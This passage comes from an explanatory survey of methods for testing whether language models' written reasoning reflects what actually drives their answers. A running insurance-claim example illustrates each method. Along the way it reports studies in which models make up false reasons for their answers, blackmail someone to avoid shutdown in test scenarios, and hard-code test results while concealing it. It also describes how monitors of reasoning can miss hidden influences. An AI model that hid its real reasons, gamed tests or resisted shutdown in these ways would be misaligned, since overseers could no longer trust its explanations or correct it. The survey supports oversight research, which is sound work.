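A hint test only covers the cues that someone chose to plant. Even if the agent acknowledged every fraud note that changed its decision, it might still treat customers differently because of a foreign name, a poor postcode or the order of the documents in the file, without mentioning it. The insurer can test for each of these only if it thinks of them first. Real influences may also be harder to isolate than a planted sentence. For example, an employee's suspicion can affect which documents go into the file, and deleting the employee's note would not undo that.

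A system can also get a perfect score when its model is no more likely to acknowledge what influenced it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a program that wraps around a model and removes a hint that the explanation does not credit. The model then receives the original question and gives its original answer, so the only swayed answers left are those that acknowledge the hint. This makes the acknowledgement rate 100%, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the program correctly recognises whether the explanation credits the hint, and some swayed answers remain to be counted. For the insurer this could be a real improvement, since an unacknowledged fraud note would no longer decide claims. But the score would reflect the removal of hints rather than any change in how openly the model explains its answers, and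 the program would not protect against an influence that it failed to recognise.

Researchers can't apply the test to the reasoning itself with many current models. Redwood Research had only summaries for the newest Claude models and for all the GPT and Gemini models. If a model mentioned the hint in 80% of the answers that the hint swayed, and the summariser dropped half of those mentions, the measured rate would be 40%. Comparing right and wrong hints within one model is safer than comparing a summarised model with an open-weight one, as long as the summariser treats both kinds of hint alike. The low rates for GPT-5.6 may therefore partly reflect its summaries.

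## Testing whether changes to the written reasoning change the answer

A text-editing test changes the model's written reasoning while keeping the question the same, then checks whether the answer changes. This differs from a hint test, which changes the question and looks for signs of that change in the reasoning. For the refused claim, the insurer would keep the whole file, including the fraud note, alter one of the agent's four steps and let the agent decide again. The insurer can do this because it runs the model itself.

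The table lists the main edits, with an example of each from the refused claim.

| Edit | In the refused claim | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Ask for a decision after step 2 | Whether later steps still affect the decision |
| Plant a mistake | Date the certificate before departure in step 2, then let the agent continue | Whether the agent builds on what it wrote |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
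| Use filler text | Replace the steps with dots | Whether extra computing time alone is enough |
| Delete one step | Remove step 3 | Whether the step is necessary |
| Keep one step | Show only step 2 | Whether the step is sufficient |
| Contradict a step | State that clause 4.2 excludes illness | Whether the decision follows the opposite claim |
| Resample | Keep steps 1 and 2 and generate the rest 50 times | How far those two steps settle the decision |

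All of these tests measure the model's own answer. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also damage reasoning steps in *FACT-E*, but they record whether a judge model prefers the undamaged version, which measures the quality of the argument rather than its effect on the model's answer.

### The original four edits

The first four edits in the table come from Lanham and colleagues, who applied them in 2023 to a model with 175 billion weights. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the reasoning averaged four sentences. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%. The model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

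The truncation test measures how often shortened reasoning leads to the same answer as the complete reasoning. The results are plotted as a curve, and the area over it is 0 if cutting the text never changes the answer and grows as the later sentences matter more. The area was 0.44 for algebra problems and 0.02 for easy school science, so removing most of the reasoning rarely changed the answer on the easier tasks. When mistakes were inserted into the reasoning instead, the areas were 0.52 for algebra and 0.07 for science.

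Filler text did not improve accuracy over answering with no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. So the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from extra computing time or from a code hidden in the wording, at least in this 2023 model.

How much the reasoning affected the answer also had little to do with whether it improved accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy on a set of logic questions by only one percentage point, yet that set had the second-largest area for truncation, 0.26. On a sentence-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points but influenced the answers as much as it did on general-knowledge questions, where it raised accuracy.

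Researchers still use these edits. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for instance, takes 50 correct answers per model and task and replaces their reasoning with dots or with a mistake that implies the opposite answer.

### Resampling, and steps that come back

Deleting a step may not remove it from the reasoning, because the model may write it again in other words when it continues. *Thought Branches* (2025) deals with this by resampling repeatedly until similar content no longer appears later in the text. Statements that plan the next stage of the work were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects, which a single deletion could easily have missed.

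*Thought Branches* argues that interpreting a single chain of thought is not enough, because the same prompt can produce many. It also examines scenarios in which models appear to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. It reports that sentences about self-preservation had unusually small effects on what the models did next, even though a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

Resampling also confirmed Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint can keep influencing a model through reasoning that never mentions it, and showed that this influence builds up gradually. Deleting the fraud note and continuing from step 3 would therefore be a poor test for the insurer, because the note may already have shaped steps 1 and 2. The agent has to start again from the beginning without the note.

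The study closest to the insurance case is *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*. It keeps the evidence from an agent's tools fixed, edits the visible reasoning, and tests whether the final answer becomes more or less likely to be supported by that evidence.

### A score from deleting and keeping steps

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* combines two of the edits into one score, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC). Its components are necessity, the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency, the share of steps that lead to the original answer when the model sees no other step.

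SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The score is 1 if every step is necessary and none is sufficient. Suppose the insurance agent's reasoning has four steps, deleting either step 2 or step 4 makes it pay, and only step 4 leads to a refusal on its own. Necessity is 2/4, sufficiency is 1/4, and SLRC is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or about 0.38. The True Thinking Score, a related measure, uses changes in the model's confidence instead of changes in its answer.

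The study tested 16 models on up to six tasks. In one task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, so its SLRC was 0.883 × 0.984 = 0.869. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, so its SLRC was 0.001 × 0.018, or practically zero. The paper concludes that o4-mini reasons through its steps, while GPT-5.4's steps are decorative.

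The arithmetic is correct, but I would not put much weight on o4-mini's score.

The first problem is that the test edited the visible reply and not the raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not release for either model. The prompts asked for a step-by-step analysis in the reply, and the program deleted sentences from it and pasted the rest into a new request. By then o4-mini had already reasoned privately, and it could do so again before it answered the new request. The score therefore describes only the visible explanation.

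The new request also included the full film review, even in the sufficiency test. A model could therefore judge the review without using the remaining step, which probably explains GPT-5.4's 98.2%. Including the review also makes o4-mini's 1.6% hard to believe. With two possible answers, guessing would match the original about half the time. To match it only 1.6% of the time, o4-mini would have had to change its answer almost every time it was given the review and one of its own sentences. Shuffling the sentences supposedly changed 91% of its answers too.

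A likelier explanation is that the program could not read many of the replies and counted them as changed answers. If a model never changes its answer but a share f of its replies is unreadable, its necessity is f, its sufficiency is 1 − f and its SLRC is f². If 93% of replies are unreadable, the SLRC is 0.86, close to o4-mini's.

The same doubt applies to the tests without reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 classified 79% of the reviews correctly with written steps but only 3% without them, and 0% under three differently worded requests for a direct answer. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so 0% points to missing or unreadable replies rather than to the paper's conclusion that the model cannot answer without reasoning. The paper also shows how much such errors can matter. Correcting the program that reads answers lowered Claude Opus's necessity on a news-sorting task from 73% to 3.5%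 and raised its accuracy from 27% to 86%.

The low scores have a different weakness. The paper argues that having several routes to the answer cannot explain GPT-5.4's low score, because a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes. However, a single route is enough if deleting steps cannot block it, and the model can still answer directly from the review in the prompt. GPT-5.4 may well not need its written steps for such an easy task, but the test cannot show what they contributed when it first wrote them.

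Comparisons within one model are more informative. In made-up reviews with a single clue, necessity was 3% for Claude Opus and 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", it rose to 35% and 28%. The refused claim resembles these mixed reviews because the clause favours the customer and the date does not. Its reasoning steps may therefore matter more than those about a one-sided review.

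### Planting a whole argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) edits the raw reasoning of 12 open-weight models by placing a flawed argument at the start. The model then continues as if it had written the argument itself. OpenAI's o3 wrote the benchmark's 7,186 flawed arguments, which cover seven kinds of task. The benchmark counts only cases where the argument opposes the answer the model's reasoning normally supports.

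A judge model then identifies the stance of each part of the output, meaning the answer that the part supports. The score for one question is

RF = C × C′ × K

C is 1 if the normal output is consistent, meaning each part keeps the stance of the text before it or identifies a reason for departing from it. C′ is the same check for the output with the planted argument. K is 1 if the planted argument changed the stance of either the reasoning or the final answer. The score is zero if any of these values is zero.

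Suppose the insurer plants the argument that any certificate within a week counts as prompt. If the agent adopts this standard and pays, it passes. If it argues for payment and then refuses without explanation, C′ is 0 and it fails.

The models passed in 50.3% of cases overall, ranging from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Most failures came from inconsistencies after the planted argument rather than from the argument having no effect. Pass rates were 24% for programming and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model must correct a mathematical error somewhere to reach the right answer, and that models often do this without stating the correction. Legal questions leave more room to follow a different argument.

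Han and colleagues' results also conflict with the claim in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* that reinforcement learning produces genuine reasoning. They compared versions of the same model trained on worked examples, before and after developers added reinforcement learning, which is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models. The pass rate fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Moreover, the two DeepSeek models that the SLRC study classes as products of reinforcement learning are distilled models, trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger R1.

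### Contradicting the first step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, contradicts the first step of an agent's reasoning, lets the agent continue and compares the two answers:

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

Here a is the original answer, a* is the answer after the edit, and S is their similarity, which a judge model rates from 0 to 1. In one case, the edit denied that humans cause global warming. The GPT-4o agent still gave nearly the same answer, with a similarity of 0.97, so its faithfulness score was 0.03. A case counts as a violation if the similarity exceeds a threshold and the edit was strong enough.

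The reported violation rates are 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. The number of cases behind these rates is unclear. The description of the experiment lists 500 queries, but the discussion lists 30 audits with an overall rate of 76.7% (23 out of 30). Thirty audits are too few to produce the three separate rates, which require at least 40 cases even with rounding: 12 for 92%, 23 for 96% and 5 for 20%.

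The direction of the result is plausible, since answers to algebra problems also depended most on the written reasoning in the 2023 experiments. But mathematics ranks near the bottom in RFEval, which uses newer models and also counts silent repairs as failures. A ranking of tasks by faithfulness can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

### From the thinking to the answer

Reasoning models first write a draft of their reasoning, then often write a new explanation with the answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) separately tests the links within the draft and the link from the draft to the answer.

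To test the links between steps in the draft, researchers insert a false restatement of the question. One version shifts every option label by one, so a model that accepts it should change its conclusion from A to B. The model passes if it follows the inserted step and changes its conclusion accordingly, or if it openly corrects the step and keeps its original conclusion. Six models passed between 46% and 58% of the time on graduate-level science questions. They usually did better when the inserted step was worded as a second thought, such as one starting with "Wait", than when it read as a normal continuation of the reasoning.

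To test the link between the draft and the answer, Xiong and colleagues change the draft's conclusion and measure two things. Draft reliance is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer with and without a further explanation. Draft-answer consistency is the share in which the answer matches the altered conclusion. On the science questions, QwQ-32B's reliance was 84%, so a further explanation rarely changed its answer, but its consistency was only 20%.

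This does not necessarily mean that QwQ ignored its draft. Half of the edits added a statement that a different answer was correct, with no argument for it. A model that disregards such a statement may be relying on everything earlier in the draft. The researchers accept that a low score is not always a fault, but they want drafts that people can use to monitor and control a model.

High sensitivity to a conclusion can be equally misleading. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested mathematics solutions that end with a line stating the answer. Removing only that line and keeping the reasoning made a small Qwen model about 19 times less sensitive to damage at the end of the text. Much of the apparent effect of the final steps came from the model copying the stated answer. Yet fewer than 5% of answers were settled early while the model was writing, so the calculations may have mattered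 during writing.

Garcia recommends three checks: asking the question with no reasoning, recording where the text states the answer, and damaging the reasoning at every position instead of a chosen few. In the insurance case, step 4 ends with "Refuse", so the insurer should remove that word before testing the other steps. Otherwise, the agent may just copy it.

### Models that openly correct the planted error

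Suppose the insurer changes step 2 to say that the certificate predates the departure. The agent continues, "Wait, the certificate is dated three days after departure," and refuses. The decision is the same, but the agent has checked the altered step against the certificate and explained why it rejected that step. This reasoning is easier to follow than most.

The measures treat this response very differently.

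| Measure | Follows the error | Corrects it openly | Returns to the old answer silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues, planted mistakes | Text mattered | Sign of after-the-fact reasoning | Sign of after-the-fact reasoning |
| Han and colleagues | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Khanzadeh | High score | Violation | Violation |
| Xiong and colleagues | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Under Han and colleagues' formula, an open correction satisfies the consistency checks, but K is 0 if the correction restores the original stance in both the reasoning and the answer. This does not explain most of the failures they found, which were inconsistencies. The problem is central for Khanzadeh, who reports that the agent often identified the contradiction and returned to its usual answer, and calls this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness.

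In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) planted errors in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning as it added pairs of three-digit numbers, let the model continue, and sorted 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 44 cases and followed it to a wrong sum in 2. In 6, it added an unnecessary step that brought the calculation back to the right sum, such as adding 500 and subtracting 325 where it should have added 175. In the other 8, its reasoning reached a wrong sum, but it then stated the right one without explanation.

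The same behaviour across the 60 cases gives the model a pass rate of 3% (2 cases) if only a changed answer counts as evidence of faithful reasoning, and 77% (46 cases) if open corrections also count.

Kang and colleagues point out that a model may detect an error because it already has the correct sum, so "wait" could be the start of a justification for a settled answer. An open correction shows that the model processed the faulty step, but not that the original step had produced the original answer. The fairest result is therefore often "undecided" rather than a pass or a fail.

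The choice of edit can reduce this uncertainty. An agent can check a false date against the certificate, but no document contradicts the sentence "I take promptly to mean within a week." If the insurer inserts that sentence and the agent accepts it but still refuses for lateness, the agent has contradicted its own standard, which would be much stronger evidence against the stated reasoning than if it had rejected a false date.

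### Edits that change what they measure

Kang and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a model may rely on a step in a normal run but stop relying on it once a researcher edits it. In their addition problems, the model writes chains such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next sum became 641. When they made this kind of edit to the second addition in 256 problems, the next number followed the edit only 21.1% of the time. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model made little use of the written step.

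They then controlled the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. They recorded attention patterns from unedited runs on other problems and forced the model to use them on the edited text. The next number now followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when, as a check, they used patterns from edited runs. Without the intervention, the model had apparently shifted its attention away from the edited number. Replacing the number inside the model's middle layers, a form of activation patching, also had more effect than changing the text.

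A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers changed both copies of 511, the next sum followed the edit every time. The model relied on the number when the two copies agreed, but mostly found the sum another way when they differed. Similarly, the model ignored a change to only the last statement of the total before its answer, but followed the change in 99.2% of cases when the researchers made it in the last two statements.

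These experiments used a model with 20 billion weights on sums it could probably do without writing anything down, so the size of the effect may be different on harder tasks. Forcing an attention pattern may also have side effects. But the results are a good reason not to conclude that a step is irrelevant just because changing one copy of a number leaves the answer the same. The paper also cites work on the opposite error, in which an edit activates a route the model does not normally use and makes an unimportant part look important.

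The insurer's certificate date also appears in more than one place. It is in the certificate and in step 2, and step 4 repeats that it is three days late. Changing step 2 alone creates a conflict that the agent can detect. Changing all three removes the conflict, but then the insurer cannot tell whether the agent responded to the document or to its own reasoning. The insurer needs both tests, and a large difference between their results would suggest that the agent had detected the edit.

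### Asking a model about a thought that someone else inserted

If inserted text changes an answer, the researcher knows one cause of that answer and can ask the model to explain the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, call their version of this test Thought Injection. They asked three open-weight models for 50 different lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They inserted a thought into the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out, for either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name).

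Without an inserted thought, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. The inserted thoughts greatly reduced this rate. The researchers then asked each model why it had not mentioned the item, and counted an answer as disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Left the item out: extreme / plausible reason | Disclosed the reason: extreme / plausible |
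|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% / 56.4% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% / 92.9% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% / 86.1% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

When the models did not disclose the reason, they usually made up another one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. One answer that did disclose it mentioned an instruction in the model's private thinking, so at least in that case the model could still access the inserted text.

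The disclosure rates are somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues put the follow-up question to all 30,000 samples with an inserted thought, including those in which the model had kept the item and so had no omission to explain. If all the disclosures came from lists that did omit the item, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would be 35.3/56.4, or 63%, instead of 35%. For extreme reasons, the same correction would raise the combined rate for the three models only from 8% to about 9%.

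The experiment shows that text in the reasoning can control an answer. But most reasoning is much less direct than an order to omit Einstein, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary steps have such control. The false explanations may not be attempts to deceive. Hao and colleagues found internal activity associated with deception and flattery while the models gave these explanations, but a model might also reject an outburst about hating humans as unlike its own reasoning, and then look for a more likely reason.

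Either way, asking the agent afterwards why it refused the claim is a poor substitute for rerunning the agent. The models were least likely to disclose the reasons that looked worst, and it would look bad to tell a customer that a colleague's note had prejudiced the decision.

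## Testing the role of stated steps inside the model

If editing a written step changes the answer, the model may only be responding to the altered text, and it may have reached its original answer in a different way. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may still hold the original information internally. Some researchers therefore change numerical values inside the model instead of the text.

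For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Activation patching copies the list from one run into another at a chosen token and layer, then lets the model continue. If the answer shifts toward the one from the run that supplied the values, the computation at that point influenced it.

### One lookup, step by step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, patched models as they solved lookup puzzles made of nonsense words, so that no model could know the answers from its training. Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind:

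- The keeper of Dovan is Relto.
- The town of Relto is Misk.
- The town of Sarn is Pell.

The question asks for the town of Dovan's keeper. The model writes "Relto" as step 1 and "Misk" as step 2, and answers "Misk". The test of step 1 then runs as follows:

1. The researcher changes the first fact to "The keeper of Dovan is Sarn" in a copy of the prompt and runs the model on it. It writes "Sarn", then "Pell".
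2. The researcher saves the activations at the word "Sarn" in step 1, from one layer, such as the eighth.
3. In the original run, the researcher overwrites the layer-8 activations at the word "Relto" in step 1 with the saved ones.
4. The model continues from there.

The prompt and the visible step still contain "Relto". If the model uses what it stored at step 1, it should now answer "Pell". The researcher knows this in advance because the third fact leads from Sarn to Pell. If the model still answers "Misk", the patch did not change the outcome. Any other answer means the patch only disrupted the calculation.

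Earlier patching studies of written reasoning mostly measured how much a patch reduced the model's performance. A drop in performance shows that something at those tokens matters. A switch to "Pell" also shows that the model used the content of the step to produce its answer.

### How often the stated steps mattered

The experiment used 250 puzzles with two to six lookups, or hops. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights, solved 224 of them in the required format.

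| Change made to Qwen3-4B's run | Answers that switched to the predicted target |
|---|---|
| Patch a stated step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edit the written step | 88.2% |

Patching the fact in the prompt gives an upper limit for comparison, because it changes the information before the model writes any reasoning. The paper reports that patching the stated steps had about 96% of this effect, but its own figures, 76.9 for the steps and 83 for the prompt, give about 93%. Either way, most of these steps affected the answer. As a check, the researchers also patched the model after it had answered, which never changed the answer.

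The patches worked in the early and middle layers but stopped working by layer 20 of 36, probably because information from the step had already reached later tokens. In the earliest layers, the activations represent little more than the word itself, so patching them is almost the same as editing the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore based their main result on layer 8, although layer 4 gave a slightly higher rate of 78.3%.

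Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every puzzle length. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.8%, and its rate fell from 68% at two hops to 30% at six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that a weaker model's steps turn into narration as problems get harder. But after a patch at the first of six steps, the model has to get five more lookups right to reach the target, and Qwen3-1.7B had produced usable solutions to only 120 of the 250 puzzles. In some of the misses, it may have used the patched step and then made an error in a later lookup. They report that at most 19% of step patches led to some other wrong answer. If that limit also holds for the small model's longest puzzles, such errors explain only part of the fall.

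### Does text editing overstate faithfulness?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two tests on the same steps for Qwen3-4B. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The text edit's success rate was 11.4 percentage points higher overall, 20.2 points higher at two hops and 6.6 at six. They conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, especially on easy problems, and recommend treating its scores as upper bounds.

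The data don't quite support that. Text editing beat even the 83% ceiling, which suggests that patching misses some real influence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the values in lower layers unchanged, so later tokens can still pick up "Relto" from them. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also covers only part of the longer one. A text edit has neither problem. Besides, written working is supposed to help in a lookup because the model can reread "Relto" and use it in the next step. So the 76.9% may be too low, and the 88.2% may be too high.

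When Kang and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's additions, however, patching the middle layers had more effect than editing the text. Because the gap can go in either direction, no fixed correction turns a text-editing score into a causal one.

The study covers two small models from one family, which always chose the most probable next token, and puzzles in which each step has exactly one right value, which is rarely true of real decisions. For the refused claim, the insurer could create a twin claim with a certificate dated on the day of departure, copy the activations from its step 2 into the original run and predict a payment. But the agent can only pay or refuse, so a patch that just disrupted its processing could also produce the predicted answer. A twin whose certificate is eight days late would allow a more specific prediction, because step 4 of the patched run should then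 contain "eight days", which the agent is unlikely to write by accident. This would test the link from step 2 to step 4, but not the link from step 4 to the refusal.

### Routes around the written reasoning

Activation patching needs a carefully matched second run. Jia, Benton and Easley look for measures that work on any task in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. Their standard, that no shortcut from the prompt to the answer should bypass the reasoning, gives them three requirements:

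- Sufficiency: a separate model that reads only the reasoning can predict the answer with little uncertainty.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

One test of completeness uses a mask, which stops the answer tokens from attending directly to the prompt. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities without and with the mask. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With invented numbers, suppose the insurance agent refuses with a probability of 95% normally and 60% when its decision cannot draw directly on the claim file. The score is

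0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.33

If the masked probability were 94%, the score would be about 0.001, which suggests almost no shortcut. The fraud note could still have influenced the decision by shaping the four steps, because the mask blocks only the direct route.

Another measure uses gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change to each token's input would affect the model's answer. If the prompt tokens account for a large share of the total effect, this suggests that the model took a shortcut around its stated reasoning, while a large share for the reasoning tokens suggests that the answer depends on that reasoning. Because the measure adds up the effects of all the tokens, a long chain of thought might get a large share simply because it is long.

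To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful, but the masking measure of necessity ranked the models in the opposite order. Comparing only two models gives weak support even to the measures that matched the judges, since a random ranking would be right half the time.

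Their training experiments are more persuasive because they changed the route the information took. The researchers trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right three quarters of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. When the researchers changed the training so that only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the weight updates, the model mentioned the guess much more often. On a programming task, models trained this way still cheated by hard-coding the results of visible tests, but their reasoning disclosed this far more often.

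The effect also carried over to hints not seen in training. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on mathematics without hints later followed wrong hints about as often as a conventionally trained version. When it did, its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of cases, while the conventional version's reasoning reflected the hint less often as training went on.

### Making the model forget a step

A model can often recover a sentence deleted from its reasoning because the fact is also stored in its parameters. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that stored knowledge through unlearning, which is extra training that makes a chosen text less probable. They had a model write out its reasoning, then unlearned one sentence by adjusting a part of the network that earlier work had identified as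 a memory store. They then had the model answer the original question again without written reasoning. They repeated this for each sentence, starting from the original model each time.

A chain of thought counts as faithful on this test if unlearning at least one step changes the answer. Across four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, between 22% and 71% of chains met this standard. Planting a mistake in the text changed the answer in 16% to 65% of cases. Unlearning changed the answer more often than planting a mistake did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

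Tutek and colleagues call their rate a lower bound on faithfulness, because the unlearning may fail to remove the relevant knowledge or the model may have another valid route to the same answer. But the rate can also be too high, because unlearning a step sometimes changes the answers to unrelated questions. For Llama-3-8B on the StrategyQA dataset, this happened 4.3% of the time. A chain has about five steps, so if these accidental changes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.957⁵, or about 20%. That is a large share of the measured rate of 31%. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the same questions, the chance is 15% and the measured rate is 71%, so accidental changes cannot explain most of that result.

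People were poor at spotting the important steps. Participants' ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step. A reviewer who picks the step that seems decisive from the agent's four may well pick the wrong one.

The method is narrower than its name suggests. It covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning, which excludes the hard problems where the model most needs that reasoning. It also tests whether the knowledge in a step supports the direct answer, not whether writing the step made a difference. The insurer would get little from it, because the certificate's date is in the claim file and the agent can read it again after any amount of unlearning. The agent's general sense of what "promptly" means is a more suitable target.

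### Removing what the reasoning and the answer share

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They identify these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each one stands for a recognisable concept.

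The researchers record the features at the point where the model is about to answer, once with the reasoning and once without it. They then subtract the shared features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

Δp = probability before removal − probability after removal

If the agent's probability of refusing fell from 0.90 to 0.30, Δp would be 0.60. In tests on five models, removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of features active in only one of the runs had almost none. The degree of overlap predicted this effect poorly. Questions with above-average overlap had an above-average Δp only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The choice of layer mattered much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

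In an earlier paper, *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features in the opposite direction, from a run with reasoning into a run without it. This made the correct answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

Wang and colleagues treat a high Δp as evidence of faithfulness, which seems too generous. For example, suspicion of fraud could be active in the insurance agent both when it decides directly and after it writes its four steps. If removing that feature made the agent pay the claim, the refusal would get a high score for a concept that the steps never mention. Their own case studies include influential concepts missing from the written reasoning. A high score is better evidence that the model reaches its answer in a similar way with and without written reasoning than that the reasoning describes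 this process correctly.

### What the tests require

All four methods generally need the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model cannot use them. The other requirements differ.

| Method | What else it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A matching run with a known alternative result | One rerun for each step and layer |
| Information-flow measures | Control over attention, or access to gradients | Masks need much more memory as texts get longer |
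| Step unlearning | Unrelated questions to check for damage | Retraining for every step |
| Feature ablation | A sparse autoencoder for that model | Training one if none exists |

Patching takes modest effort for one disputed refusal. Testing four steps at each of 36 layers requires 144 partial reruns and a twin claim. Doing this for all 10,000 monthly refusals would require 1.44 million partial reruns, and someone would have to write a suitable twin for every claim.

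### Translating internal activity into text

These tests start from the model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain whole networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations directly.

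The Jacobian lens, a relatively simple tool, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In the Dovan puzzle, it might show "Relto" even if the model wrote only "Misk". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds such intermediate results more reliably.

Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the trained systems reached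 0.6 to 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

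The descriptions can also be wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the training rewards reconstruction and does not require an accurate account of the model's thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often get the general theme right but invent details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they check by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in the original language.

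In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for monitoring activations. Trained natural language autoencoders are available for some popular open models, so the insurer might be able to translate its agent's activations at step 4 into text. A mention of fraud in that text would prove little, since the note is in the input and the agent could represent it without acting on it. It would be more useful to find the customer's foreign name mentioned, because the insurer would then have something new to change in a rerun.

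## Measuring reasoning depth and checking it against causal tests

Reasoning depth is how much successive computation went into an answer. An insurer might want to measure it to tell whether a refusal was considered or reflexive. But researchers use the term for at least four different quantities, and an answer can be deep by one measure and shallow by another.

| Sense of depth | What to count | In the refused claim |
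|---|---|---|
| Length of text | Tokens | About 70 |
| Stated steps | Separate statements in the reasoning | 4 |
| Layers | How far up the model a prediction travels before it settles | Different for every token |
| Causal chain | Successive steps that carry evidence to the answer | 2 if the late certificate worked through steps 2 and 4, 0 if the note acted directly |

Counting tokens and steps requires only the text, counting layers requires the model's activations, and finding the causal chain requires interventions. The agent could double the length of its reasoning by apologising to the customer, or add a fifth step about the season, without making the causal chain longer.

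### Length and difficulty

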